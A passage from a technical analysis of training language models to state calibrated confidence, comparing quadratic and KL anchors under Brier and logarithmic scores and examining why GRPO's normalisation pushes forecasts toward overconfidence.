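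Newton's method, which follows the tangent of h to zero, is faster here. Starting from q = 0.3, it reaches 0.4230 after one step and 0.4250 after two. The first step also gives a useful approximation to the error when β is small:

c − q ≈ (β/2)(logit c0 − logit q) / (1 + β/(2q(1 − q))).

The numerator is the bound, apart from its sign, and the denominator shows roughly how much the bound overstates the error.

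| β | Report | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.0149 | 0.0152 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.476 | 1.52 |

At β = 0.01 the bound is within 3% of the error. At β = 1 it exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Because c lies between q and c0, the error is at most 0.6, which is a tighter limit. The bound replaces logit c with logit q, which is a good approximation only when the report c is close to q.

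A system with an answering threshold of 0.818 would correctly abstain at all three anchor weights, although the report at β = 1 is close to the threshold. Che and colleagues extend the decision-loss result for the quadratic anchor to the Bernoulli KL anchor, where the loss is of order β² under the same margin condition.

The reference confidence now matters through its logit. Rearranging the balance condition gives

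c + (β/2)logit c = q + (β/2)logit c0,

so any noise in logit c0 carries over to the report. Near certainty, small differences in c0 are large differences in its logit. With q = 0.3 and β = 0.01, the report settles at 0.315 for c0 = 0.9, 0.327 for c0 = 0.99 and 0.338 for c0 = 0.999. The last two references differ by less than 0.01, yet the gap between the trained reports is slightly larger than the gap between the references themselves. Whether a reference model says 99% or 99.9% may have little to do with the question, but this anchor preserves the distinction.

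### Behaviour near 0 and 1

As the report c approaches 0 or 1, the anchor's slope, β(logit c − logit c0), grows without limit in magnitude, while the Brier score's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude. Close enough to either end, the anchor's slope is larger than the score's, so the trained report never reaches 0 or 1, even on a question where certainty would be right.

Take a question that the model always gets wrong, so that q = 0, and keep c0 = 0.9 and β = 0.01. The balance condition becomes

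−2c = 0.01(logit c − 2.197),

and its solution is about 0.029. On a question that the model always gets right, the report settles at about 0.989.

The logit of 0 is minus infinity, so the bound is infinite at q = 0 and tells a developer nothing. Che and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that q stays away from 0 and 1. A slight change to the argument gives a finite bound without that assumption. Suppose that both q and β are below c0. If the report is at most β, the error is at most β too. If the report is above β, then logit c is above logit β, and the balance condition makes the error less than

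(β/2)(logit c0 − logit β).

The error is therefore at most the larger of these two quantities. For c0 = 0.9 and β = 0.01, this bound is 0.034 for every q below c0, and the actual error at q = 0 is 0.029. The bound shrinks like β ln(1/β), slightly more slowly than β.

An error of 0.01 at the top of the scale can still change decisions when the threshold is strict. Solving the balance condition for q at c = t shows that the system answers only if

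q > t + (β/2)(logit t − logit c0).

With t = 0.99, c0 = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.002. No true probability can exceed 1, so the system would abstain on every question, including those it always gets right. A developer who wants to use such a threshold has to either correct the reports first, lower β or drop the anchor.

Che and colleagues describe the diverging slope as an advantage because it pushes reports away from the useless extremes. How much it helps during training depends on how the model computes c. In their simulated model, c is a weighted average of two trainable numbers, so the slope in c carries over to those numbers without a factor that vanishes at the extremes.

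Many confidence components instead compute c = σ(u) from a trainable score u. The slope in u is then

c(1 − c)[2(q − c) − β(u − u0)],

where u0 is the logit of c0. The factor c(1 − c) is the one that weakened the anchor on the answer-or-abstain decision, and here too it shrinks faster than u − u0 grows. A report that starts at 0.999 has its pull scaled down to about a thousandth. The solution doesn't move, and the bracket still points towards it, but training could take a long time to get there. The danger is smaller than for abstention because the score pulls each report towards its own q, not towards an end of the scale, unless q itself is 0 or 1.

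### Does the direction of the KL matter?

The direction of the KL determined whether the anchor on the decision to answer kept pulling as the model stopped answering. Che and colleagues call the direction "moot" for a report. They give no calculation for the reversed anchor, β·KL(c0‖c), so we derive one below from the same objective.

Papers differ in which direction they call the reverse KL, so writing out the arguments avoids confusion. Che and colleagues use the name for KL(reference‖trained). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which both concern anchors on a model's text, call that the forward KL and use "reverse" for KL(trained‖reference).

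Only the terms −c0 ln c − (1 − c0) ln(1 − c) in KL(c0‖c) depend on c. They are the logarithmic score's expected penalty if the answer were right with probability c0. The reversed anchor is therefore equivalent to adding an artificial case with label c0 for every question, as the quadratic anchor was, except that the logarithmic score judges it. Differentiating gives

d/dc KL(c0‖c) = −c0/c + (1 − c0)/(1 − c) = (c − c0)/(c(1 − c)).

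Setting β times this equal to the Brier slope and multiplying by c(1 − c) gives

2(q − c)c(1 − c) = β(c − c0).

This equation is cubic in c, so its solutions can be written as a formula, unlike with the usual direction of the KL divergence. For q between 0 and 1 it has three real solutions, one below 0, one above 1, and one between 0 and 1, which is the report.

There is again only one solution in the allowed range because the anchor's slope rises with c throughout. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), in an analysis of reports under the logarithmic score, derives the expression that proves it. The derivative of (c − c0)/(c(1 − c)) is

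(c² − 2c0c + c0)/(c(1 − c))².

The numerator is a quadratic in c with discriminant 4c0(c0 − 1), which is negative, so the numerator is always positive. The report again lies between q and c0.

For the running example, the direction makes only a moderate difference. The reversed anchor leaves the report at 0.314, 0.403 and 0.730 for β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, compared with 0.315, 0.425 and 0.776 for the usual one. When β is small and q is well inside the interval, the error is approximately

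(β/2)(c0 − q)/(q(1 − q)),

which is of order β, as it is for the usual direction. On the question with q = 0.2 and c0 = 0.70 that produced the largest error in the numerical check, reversing the KL at β = 0.01 would raise the error from 1.08β to 1.44β.

The approximation breaks down at q = 0, where it divides by zero. The cubic then becomes

2c²(1 − c) = β(c0 − c).

For small β the solution is small too, so 1 − c is close to 1 and c0 − c is close to c0. That leaves 2c² ≈ βc0, or

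c ≈ √(βc0/2).

With c0 = 0.9 and β = 0.01 this is 0.067. Solving the cubic numerically gives 0.0668, and at that value both sides equal 0.00833. The table compares the two directions for other anchor weights, with q = 0 and c0 = 0.9 throughout.

| β | Report, KL(c‖c0) | Report, KL(c0‖c) | √(βc0/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0286 | 0.0668 | 0.0671 |
| 0.001 | 0.0039 | 0.0212 | 0.0212 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00049 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

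Making the anchor a hundred times weaker reduces the error by a factor of nearly 60 in the usual direction, KL(c‖c0), but only 10 in the reversed direction, KL(c0‖c), because the two slopes grow at different rates near c = 0. The slope of KL(c‖c0) grows like ln(1/c), and the penalty at c = 0 is finite (2.3 for this reference). The slope of KL(c0‖c) grows like c0/c, and the penalty at c = 0 is infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes the same property for text and calls the reversed direction "mode-covering", meaning that it penalises the trained model for giving too little probability to text that was likely under the reference.

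The remark by Che and colleagues is therefore right under their stated restriction on q, and both directions do push reports away from 0 and 1 everywhere. The restriction is doing real work, though. For a small q the reversed anchor's report is roughly

(q + √(q² + 2βc0))/2,

so the error is of order β only when q is well above √(2βc0). At β = 0.01 and c0 = 0.9 that quantity is 0.13. A hard question with q = 0.05 falls below it, and its error is 0.046 with the reversed anchor, against 0.024 with the usual one. Neither error would matter to a system that answers above 0.818. They would matter to one that uses low reports, for example to decide which answers are so doubtful that a person needn't read them.

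The square root also depends on pairing this anchor with the Brier score, whose slope stays bounded near 0. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, both slopes contain the factor 1/(c(1 − c)). It cancels, and the report under the reversed anchor is

c = (q + βc0)/(1 + β).

This is a weighted average, as under the Brier score with a quadratic anchor. At q = 0 and β = 0.01 the average is 0.009, so the error is of order β even at the end of the scale.

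## The two anchors compared at equal strength

An anchor weight of 0.01 has a different effect under each anchor. In the running example (q = 0.3, c0 = 0.9), the report is 0.003 away from q under the quadratic anchor and 0.015 away under the KL anchor. By this measure the KL anchor looks about five times as strong, but a different way of matching the two makes it weaker.

### What β measures

The quadratic anchor pulls with slope β(c − c0) and the KL anchor with slope β(logit c − logit c0). Differentiating once more gives the curvature, which measures how quickly the pull grows as the report moves. It is β everywhere for the quadratic anchor and β/(c(1 − c)) for the KL anchor. For small movements around c0, the KL anchor therefore behaves like a quadratic anchor of weight

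β/(c0(1 − c0)).

The KL anchor's curvature at c0 is β/(c0(1 − c0)), which is 4β at c0 = 0.5, about 11β at 0.9 and about 101β at 0.99. The quadratic anchor gives the same penalty to a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 as to a fall from 0.50 to 0.49. The KL anchor penalises the first fall far more, because that fall doubles the stated chance of being wrong from 1% to 2%.

### Why the KL error is larger at the same β

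The slope of logit x is 1/(x(1 − x)). Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, this slope is never less than 4, and so for any two probabilities a and b

|logit a − logit b| ≥ 4|a − b|.

Suppose that c0 is above q, and let c′ be the report under the quadratic anchor, where 2(q − c′) = β(c′ − c0). At that same point, the slope of the KL-anchored objective is

2(q − c′) − β(logit c′ − logit c0) = β[(logit c0 − logit c′) − (c0 − c′)].

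The bracket is at least 3(c0 − c′), which is positive, so the KL-anchored objective is still increasing at c′. Its maximum therefore lies above c′, further from q. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies when the reference is below q.

Repeating the comparison with a quadratic anchor of weight 4β shows that the KL anchor's error is at least as large as that anchor's, which is

(2β/(1 + 2β))|c0 − q|.

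For small β, this minimum error is about four times the error that the quadratic anchor leaves at weight β. In the running example with β = 0.01, the minimum is 0.012 and the actual error is 0.015.

Integrating the slope inequality from c0 to c gives

KL(c‖c0) ≥ 2(c − c0)²,

which is Pinsker's inequality for yes/no probabilities. Its general form bounds the KL divergence between any two distributions from below, using the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) calls it the most celebrated inequality between divergences. For anchors, it means that the KL penalty is at least as large as a quadratic penalty of weight 4β. Pinsker's inequality alone wouldn't prove where the report settles, because that depends on the slopes of the penalties and not on their sizes.

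The inequality is loose near 0 and 1. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows the practical effect in another setting. When an observed frequency is close to zero, a confidence bound based directly on the KL divergence is much tighter than one that goes through Pinsker's inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives an elementary proof of a sharper version, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, whose constant depends on the second argument:

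KL(c‖c0) ≥ (logit c0/(2c0 − 1))·(c − c0)².

At c0 = 0.9 the constant is 2.75, so the KL penalty is at least that of a quadratic anchor with weight 5.5β. At c0 = 0.99 the weight is 9.4β, far below the 101β that applies to small movements. The KL penalty equals this lower bound at c = 1 − c0, so the lower weight is accurate for large movements. With an extreme reference, the KL anchor therefore penalizes small movements much more heavily, relative to their squared size, than large ones.

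Pinsker's inequality also gives a rough bound on the error for any anchor paired with the logarithmic score. The best report can't do worse than reporting q outright, so its misreporting cost, KL(q‖c), is at most the anchor's penalty at q. Hence

|c − q| ≤ √(penalty at q / 2).

With the KL anchor at β = 0.01, the bound in the running example is 0.072, while the actual error is 0.006. A bound of order √β is much weaker than one of order β, but it can be computed without knowing the anchor's slope. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) extends Pinsker's inequality to other strictly proper scores.

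### Matching the curvature at c0

A developer might choose β by measuring how far reports drift on questions where the reference was roughly right. This amounts to matching the anchors' curvature at c0. When the curvatures match at c0 = 0.9, the quadratic anchor has 11.1 times the weight of the KL anchor.

| KL weight β | Quadratic, same β | KL(c‖c0) | Quadratic, matched at c0 |
|---|---|---|---|
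| 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.808 |

The KL report is now the closer of the two to q = 0.3. To see why, look for the quadratic anchor that would leave the report exactly where the KL anchor leaves it. Setting the two slopes equal at that report gives a weight of

β·(logit c0 − logit c)/(c0 − c).

The fraction is the average slope of the logit curve between c and c0. The curve is steep at 0.9 and flattens towards 0.5, so the average over a large drop is well below the slope at 0.9. In the three rows, this average is 5.1, 5.3 and 7.7, compared with a slope of 11.1 at c0. The KL anchor therefore resists the first small step down from 0.9 as strongly as the matched quadratic anchor does, but resists further steps less strongly.

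The logit curve gets steeper above 0.9, so the order reverses again and the KL anchor is now the stronger one. On a question with q = 0.99 and a KL weight of 0.01, the KL report is 0.981 and the matched quadratic report is 0.985. The Brier score treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so this asymmetry around 0.9 comes entirely from the anchor. The logit curve is flattest at 0.5, so with a reference of 0.5 the KL anchor is stronger than its matched quadratic in both directions.

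The conversion becomes unusable when the reference is extreme. The next table varies c0, with q fixed at 0.3 and the KL weight at 0.01.

| Reference c0 | Quadratic, same β | KL(c‖c0) | Quadratic, matched at c0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 0.9 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| 0.99 | 0.303 | 0.327 | 0.532 |
| 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.338 | 0.883 |

At c0 = 0.999, the matched quadratic weight is 10, which is large enough to keep the reported probability near 0.9 on a question the model usually gets wrong. When a model's reference probability varies from question to question, no single factor converts between the weights of the two anchors.

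### The effect on decisions

Under the KL anchor, the rule for answering is simple even though the report has no formula. A system with threshold t answers only if

q > t + (β/2)(logit t − logit c0).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, logit t is ln λ, and the KL anchor shifts the threshold by (β/2)(ln λ − logit c0). With λ = 4.5 and c0 = 0.9, the shift is −(β/2) ln 2, because the reference odds of 9 are twice λ. At β = 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.0035 with the KL anchor and by 0.0004 with the quadratic anchor.

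| Threshold t | Quadratic, same β | KL(c‖c0) | Quadratic, matched at c0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 0.818 | 0.8178 | 0.8147 | 0.8136 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9905 | 1.002 | 0.995 |

Each entry is the value of q above which the system answers, for c0 = 0.9 and a KL weight of 0.01. None of the anchors changes any decision at t = 0.9, where the threshold equals the reference. The KL anchor distorts decisions less than its matched quadratic anchor when t is below 0.9, and more when t is above 0.9. At t = 0.99, the system never answers under the KL anchor but still answers the questions it is most reliable on under either quadratic anchor.

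Under the margin condition, the lost utility is of order β² for both anchors, but the constants differ. If q is uniform on [0, 1], t = 0.818 and β = 0.01, the loss per question is about 0.00003 with the KL anchor and 0.0000005 with the quadratic anchor of the same weight, a ratio of about 70. Both losses are negligible at this threshold, where perfect decisions would earn 0.091.

### Other pairings of score and anchor

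For any strictly proper score with any smooth anchor, solving the balance condition Γ″(c)(q − c) = A′(c) for q gives

q = c + A′(c)/Γ″(c).

This means dividing the anchor's slope by 2 for the Brier score and multiplying it by c(1 − c) for the logarithmic score. With the reversed anchor, the factor c(1 − c) cancels, which gives the weighted average in the last row below.

| Score | Anchor | q for a given report c | How to find c |
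|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | quadratic | c + (β/2)(c − c0) | (2q + βc0)/(2 + β) |
| Brier | KL(c‖c0) | c + (β/2)(logit c − logit c0) | numerically |
| Brier | KL(c0‖c) | c + (β/2)(c − c0)/(c(1 − c)) | cubic equation |
| Logarithmic | quadratic | c + βc(1 − c)(c − c0) | cubic equation |
| Logarithmic | KL(c‖c0) | c + βc(1 − c)(logit c − logit c0) | numerically |
| Logarithmic | KL(c0‖c) | c + β(c − c0) | (q + βc0)/(1 + β) |

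Che and colleagues derive the first two rows, and the others follow from the balance condition.

The next table gives the reports for c0 = 0.9, first on the running example and then on a question the model always gets wrong.

| Score and anchor | q = 0.3, β = 0.1 | q = 0.3, β = 1 | q = 0, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, quadratic | 0.329 | 0.500 | 0.0045 |
| Brier, KL(c‖c0) | 0.425 | 0.776 | 0.029 |
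| Brier, KL(c0‖c) | 0.403 | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| Logarithmic, quadratic | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, KL(c‖c0) | 0.364 | 0.654 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| Logarithmic, KL(c0‖c) | 0.355 | 0.600 | 0.0089 |

The logarithmic score gives lower reports than the Brier score for every anchor. This is partly because of scale. At c = 0.3, the logarithmic score corrects errors with a factor of 4.8, compared with 2 for the Brier score, so the same β is a weaker anchor. Halving the logarithmic score would make the two corrections roughly equal in the middle of the range.

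The last column reflects how the scores' slopes change as the report c falls, not a difference in scale. At q = 0 the Brier score's slope is −2c, which shrinks toward zero with c, so even a weak anchor soon balances it. The logarithmic score's slope is −1/(1 − c), which stays close to −1 when c is small. The KL anchor's pull grows only with the logarithm of 1/c, so the report must become exponentially small before the anchor balances the logarithmic score. The report's logit ends up near logit c0 − 1/β.

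The quadratic anchor's pull never exceeds βc0 in this direction. At β = 0.01 this maximum is less than 1, so the report falls to 0. A designer who uses the logarithmic score would usually clip the reports, and the clipping limit would then set how low these reports can go.

### Anchored reports as pooled forecasts

The weighted averages of q and c0 also appear in opinion pooling, which combines several probability forecasts into one. For example, three weather models might put the chance that a hurricane directly hits a city at 10%, 25% and 70%. For a yes/no event like this, a linear pool averages the probabilities, while a logarithmic pool averages their logits.

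Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match a pooling method to each proper score. They average the values of Γ′, the slope of the score's Savage curve, and choose the pooled forecast p that satisfies

Γ′(p) = w₁Γ′(p₁) + w₂Γ′(p₂) + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. They call this quasi-arithmetic pooling. For the Brier score Γ′(p) is 2p − 1, so the result is a linear pool. For the logarithmic score Γ′(p) is logit p, so the result is a logarithmic pool.

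The Brier score with a quadratic anchor fits this correspondence, because its report is the linear pool of q and c0 with weights 2/(2 + β) and β/(2 + β). The logarithmic score with the anchor KL(c0‖c) seems to contradict it, since it also gives a linear pool. The order of the arguments explains the difference. The pool of Neyman and Roughgarden minimises a weighted sum of divergences that have the pooled forecast as their first argument. Misreporting costs have the report as their second argument, so training with this score and anchor minimises

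KL(q‖c) + β·KL(c0‖c).

*And, Or, and the Two KL Projections* (Ortega, 2024) explains that a sum of KL divergences is smallest at the linear mixture when the combined distribution is the second argument, and at the geometric mixture, or logarithmic pool, when it is the first. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses the same asymmetry to derive each pool as the optimum of a scoring problem. Order doesn't matter for the Brier score because (c − q)² is symmetric in c and q.

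To get a logarithmic pool from a KL anchor, training would have to minimise KL(c‖q) + β·KL(c‖c0). No score can supply the first term, because a score depends only on the report and the outcome. The difference between the average scores of two fixed reports is therefore linear in q, whereas the difference between KL(c₁‖q) and KL(c₂‖q) is a constant plus a multiple of logit q. When the usual KL anchor is paired with the logarithmic score, the report comes second in the score's KL term and first in the anchor's, and no simple average solves the resulting equation.

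Pooling makes sense when nobody knows which forecaster is right. In the formulas above, q is right by definition, so any weight on c0 makes the report worse. The case for an anchor is stronger if training provides only a noisy estimate of q. Suppose that the estimate comes from 20 graded answers to a question with q = 0.3. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105. With a quadratic anchor, the weight that minimises the report's mean squared error is

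β = 2 × variance/(c0 − q)²,

which is 0.058 for c0 = 0.9 and 2.1 for c0 = 0.4. A heavy anchor is worthwhile only when the reference was already close. A real model also learns about a question from similar ones, which reduces both the variance and the best β.

### Choosing between them

No published experiment appears to compare the two anchors on a language model, so the following choices are inferences from the formulas.

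The quadratic anchor seems preferable if the score is Brier and many questions have true probabilities near 0 or 1. On a question that the model always gets right, with c0 = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the report ends up at 0.9995 with the quadratic anchor, 0.995 with the matched quadratic anchor, and 0.989 with the KL anchor. The KL anchor is better if training tends to push reports all the way to 0 or 1 by mistake, because its pull grows without limit as the report approaches either value.

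A reference c0 that is both extreme and wrong is a realistic concern. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters on a few high values before reinforcement learning and stays clustered during it, even as a calibration reward lowers the average error. The trained models still had trouble reporting low confidence on hard questions. At a fixed small β, the quadratic anchor handles such references better because its error stays below β/2 however extreme c0 is. It also works at c0 = 1, where the KL anchor would need clipping.

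If the developer instead matches the anchors on small movements around c0, the KL anchor has the advantage, because the matched quadratic weight becomes very large. Using one modest quadratic weight for all questions avoids this problem, but it holds confident reports less firmly where they were right.

The Brier score with a quadratic anchor and the logarithmic score with KL(c0‖c) are better suited to a developer who needs to predict reports in advance. If c0 is constant, both also make the report a linear function of q. A developer who only wants to correct the reports afterwards doesn't need a formula for c, since every pairing gives q directly.

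An experiment could test the matched comparison with a model that computes its report as a number. On questions with q near 0.3 and c0 near 0.9, reports should end up around 0.43 with a KL weight of 0.1 and around 0.51 with the matched quadratic anchor. On questions with q near 0.99, the KL reports should be further from q, at about 0.951 compared with 0.958 for the quadratic anchor. If the gap at q near 0.3 did not appear, the most likely explanation would be that shared parameters or unfinished training, rather than the anchor's shape, determine the reports.

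## When the confidence is a sampled token

The formulas for anchored reports assume that training sets the reported number directly. A language model that writes its confidence as text samples the number instead, so on the same question it might write 90% in one response and 80% in the next. Training changes how likely each number is. We write π(c) for the probability that the trained model reports c on a given question, and π0(c) for the same probability in the reference model.

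If the answer is fixed, the expected Brier penalty becomes an average over the possible reports. With m for the mean report and v for its variance, the penalty is

(m − q)² + v + q(1 − q).

The score penalises spread as well as a wrong average, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the report closest to q. A computed report has the same optimum, apart from rounding. But when the report is sampled, training reaches that optimum differently, and an anchor has a different effect.

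### Reports that the model rarely tries

Suppose that each possible report has its own logit. Let R(c) = −(c − q)² be the part of the expected score that depends on the report, and R̄ its average over the reports that the model writes. The slope of the expected score in the logit of c is then

π(c)[R(c) − R̄].

The factor π(c) weakens the training signal for an unlikely report, much as a(1 − a) did for the decision to answer.

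In the running example (q = 0.3), the model might write 0.9 in 96% of responses, 0.8 in almost all the rest and 0.3 in one response per million. The slope would then be 0.0042 for the report of 0.8 and 0.00000036 for the report of 0.3. Training would therefore raise the logit of 0.8 about 12,000 times as fast as the logit of 0.3, even though 0.3 is the right report. With 32 responses per question, 0.3 would appear about once in 31,000 questions.

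Reports are therefore likely to move in small steps through numbers the model already uses. Shared parameters may speed this up, since a model that learns to write 0.8 more often may also become more likely to write 0.7. Still, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds that clusters of high confidence persist through reinforcement learning, which fits the slow start.

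### The ordinary KL anchor on a report

Unlike a computed report, a sampled report has a distribution that the usual policy KL can compare with the reference model's. The anchored objective is

−Σ π(c)(c − q)² − β Σ π(c) ln(π(c)/π0(c)),

where the sums run over all possible reports. To find the optimum, define

π*(c) = π0(c) · e^(−(c − q)²/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −(c − q)² = β ln(π*(c)/π0(c)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

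β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*),

which is largest when π = π*. The trained model therefore keeps the reference model's distribution but multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks with distance from q.

This exponential form is a standard result for rewards with a KL penalty. Applying it to a Brier-scored report is this section's own calculation, not a result from Che and colleagues. The calculation assumes a fixed answer, rewards that the training method doesn't rescale, and a distribution that training can set freely for each question. If the model writes an analysis before the number, π0(c) is the overall probability of report c across all the analyses the reference model might write.

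Now suppose that π0 is a bell curve with mean c0 and variance s², and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. Multiplying the bell curve by the exponential factor gives another bell curve, with mean

q + (β/(β + 2s²))(c0 − q)

and variance βs²/(β + 2s²). The table gives the mean report for the running example (q = 0.3, c0 = 0.9).

| Anchor | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, on the value | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.315 |
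| Policy KL, s = 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.500 | 0.729 |
| Policy KL, s = 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| Policy KL, s = 0.02 | 0.633 | 0.856 | 0.891 |

At β = 0.01 and s = 0.05, the policy KL gives a mean report of 0.70, compared with 0.303 for the quadratic anchor with the same β. A quadratic anchor would need a weight of β/s², which is 4 here, to give the same mean as the policy KL. A KL weight that looks small can therefore strongly limit how far the report moves if the reference model writes nearly the same number every time. A developer can estimate s by sampling the reference model repeatedly on one question.

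With the logarithmic score, a similar calculation works without ignoring the limits. Let π0 be a beta distribution, a standard bell-like family on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean c0 and variance c0(1 − c0)/(n + 1). A larger n makes it narrower. The trained distribution is then also a beta distribution, with mean

(q + βnc0)/(1 + βn).

For s = 0.05 and c0 = 0.9, n is 35, and the mean report at β = 0.01 is 0.456. This mean is the same weighted average that the logarithmic score gives with an anchor KL(c0‖c) on the value, except that here n multiplies the anchor weight.

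### How much depends on the tails

The figure of 0.70 depends heavily on the bell shape. A bell curve with s = 0.05 makes a report of 0.3 e^72 (about 10³¹) times less likely than a report of 0.9. A language model's probabilities may fall much more slowly.

The training term multiplies the odds of 0.3 over 0.9 by e^(0.36/β), which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ at β = 0.01. If the reference model wrote 0.3 once in a trillion responses and 0.9 in nearly all the others, the optimal trained model would write 0.3 more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.05 the factor is only about 1,300, so 0.3 would become more common than 0.9 only if the reference model wrote it more often than about once in 1,300 responses.

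However, sampling won't find a report that comes up once in a trillion responses. With a heavy-tailed reference, training can stay near the numbers the model already writes even when the calibrated optimum exists. Loosening the anchor wouldn't fix this, but teaching the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning might, because it would make low reports common enough to earn rewards. It would also increase s.

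### Why GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

The training method can move the optimum even without an anchor. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes/no event and rewarded them with the logarithmic score. They compared four methods:

- Standard GRPO.
- GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation.
- RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses.
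- PPO, which subtracts a prediction of the reward from a separate learned component.

The simplest test used a toy model that reported a probability by choosing one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99. The 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. The second test used Qwen3-4B and results from a large gene experiment. The model had to state the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

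| Method | Calibration error, toy model | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the toy test, GRPO pushed the reported probability to 0.99 when the true probability was above 0.5 and to 0.01 when it was below. Since the true rates were spread evenly, the average rate in the upper half should be about 0.75, so the expected error is about 0.24, which matches the observed error. In the gene test, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the step where the other methods did best, although GRPO's validation reward had started to fall earlier. Stopping earlier might have reduced its error.

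The cause is that all the reports in a group face the same outcome. Let q be the probability of "yes", and suppose that the reports cluster around m with a small spread s. Under the Brier score, if the outcome is "yes", raising a report increases its reward at a rate of 2(1 − m), and the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − m)s. Dividing leaves a push of 1/s. If the outcome is "no", the rate is −2m, the standard deviation is 2ms, and the push is −1/s. The average push is

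q/s − (1 − q)/s = (2q − 1)/s.

The average push no longer depends on the current report m, so the report doesn't stop when it reaches q. It rises to the top of the scale if q is above 0.5 and falls to the bottom if q is below 0.5. Without the division, the average push is 2(q − m), which is zero when m = q.

Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the biased advantage and estimate its size by simulation. The small-spread limit, which is this report's own calculation, gives the same push for any score in which "yes" rewards higher reports and "no" rewards lower ones, because the division removes the size of each slope and keeps only its sign. This supports their conjecture that the bias affects strictly proper scores in general. They had checked the advantages for both the Brier and logarithmic scores.

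The factor 2q − 1 also appeared when GRPO replaced every designed penalty with an effective penalty of 1. The practical harm is the same for a system with a threshold above 0.5. Accuracy in the table hardly changes because that metric uses a threshold of exactly 0.5.

The remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec prove that the expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times the true one, where G is the group size. This factor arises because the average includes each response's own reward, and its only effect is to slow training. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) gives the same factor, 3/4 for four samples, for a training recipe that divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch. Dividing by the minibatch's standard deviation should do much less harm than dividing by the group's, because "yes" and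 "no" outcomes on one question then share nearly the same divisor.

The KL anchor did little to prevent overconfidence. All the Qwen3-4B runs used a KL weight β of 0.001, and GRPO still led to overconfidence. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation also has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, so the anchor weakens as the rewards become more alike.

### Confidence in an answer is less exposed

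When a model answers a question and rates its answer, a group of responses can contain both right and wrong answers. When it does, the standard deviation comes mostly from the gap between them, and most of the bias disappears.

A smaller bias remains, because a response's own outcome shifts the share of right answers in its group by 1/G and its own reward enters the standard deviation. Expanding both effects to first order in 1/G, for tightly clustered reports and groups that contain both right and wrong answers, gives a report of about

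q + 3(q − 1/2)/G.

This is also the report's own calculation. At q = 0.3 and G = 32, the reported probability would be 0.281, so the distortion is small but again away from 0.5.

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong behave like the gene questions. Their rewards differ only because the reports differ, and the division magnifies those differences. With G = 32, about 3% of groups contain only right answers when q = 0.9, and about 19% do when q = 0.95. This happens most often on very easy and very hard questions. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in RLCR by leaving out the division.

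### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to state, at a given point in an American football game, the probability that the team in possession would win. Rewarding the model with its Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse.

They blame two mechanisms. One is that a single result is a noisy stand-in for the probability behind it, so the reward pulls the model towards whatever happened. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores 0.07 more than a report of 0.6 when the team wins and 0.13 less when it loses. Its average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.092, so it takes about 84 independent results before the advantage is as large as its standard error. Plays from one game share a result, so more than 84 plays are needed.

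The other mechanism was that, when the model reasoned in words before giving a probability, training on that probability also made the reasoning incoherent.

Singh and colleagues fixed the noise by replacing the actual result with an empirical win rate, the share of past games that the team won from a similar state of play. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model predict directly or masked the gradient so that it changed only the final number. A 7-billion-parameter model that predicted directly then matched the calibration of the betting market.

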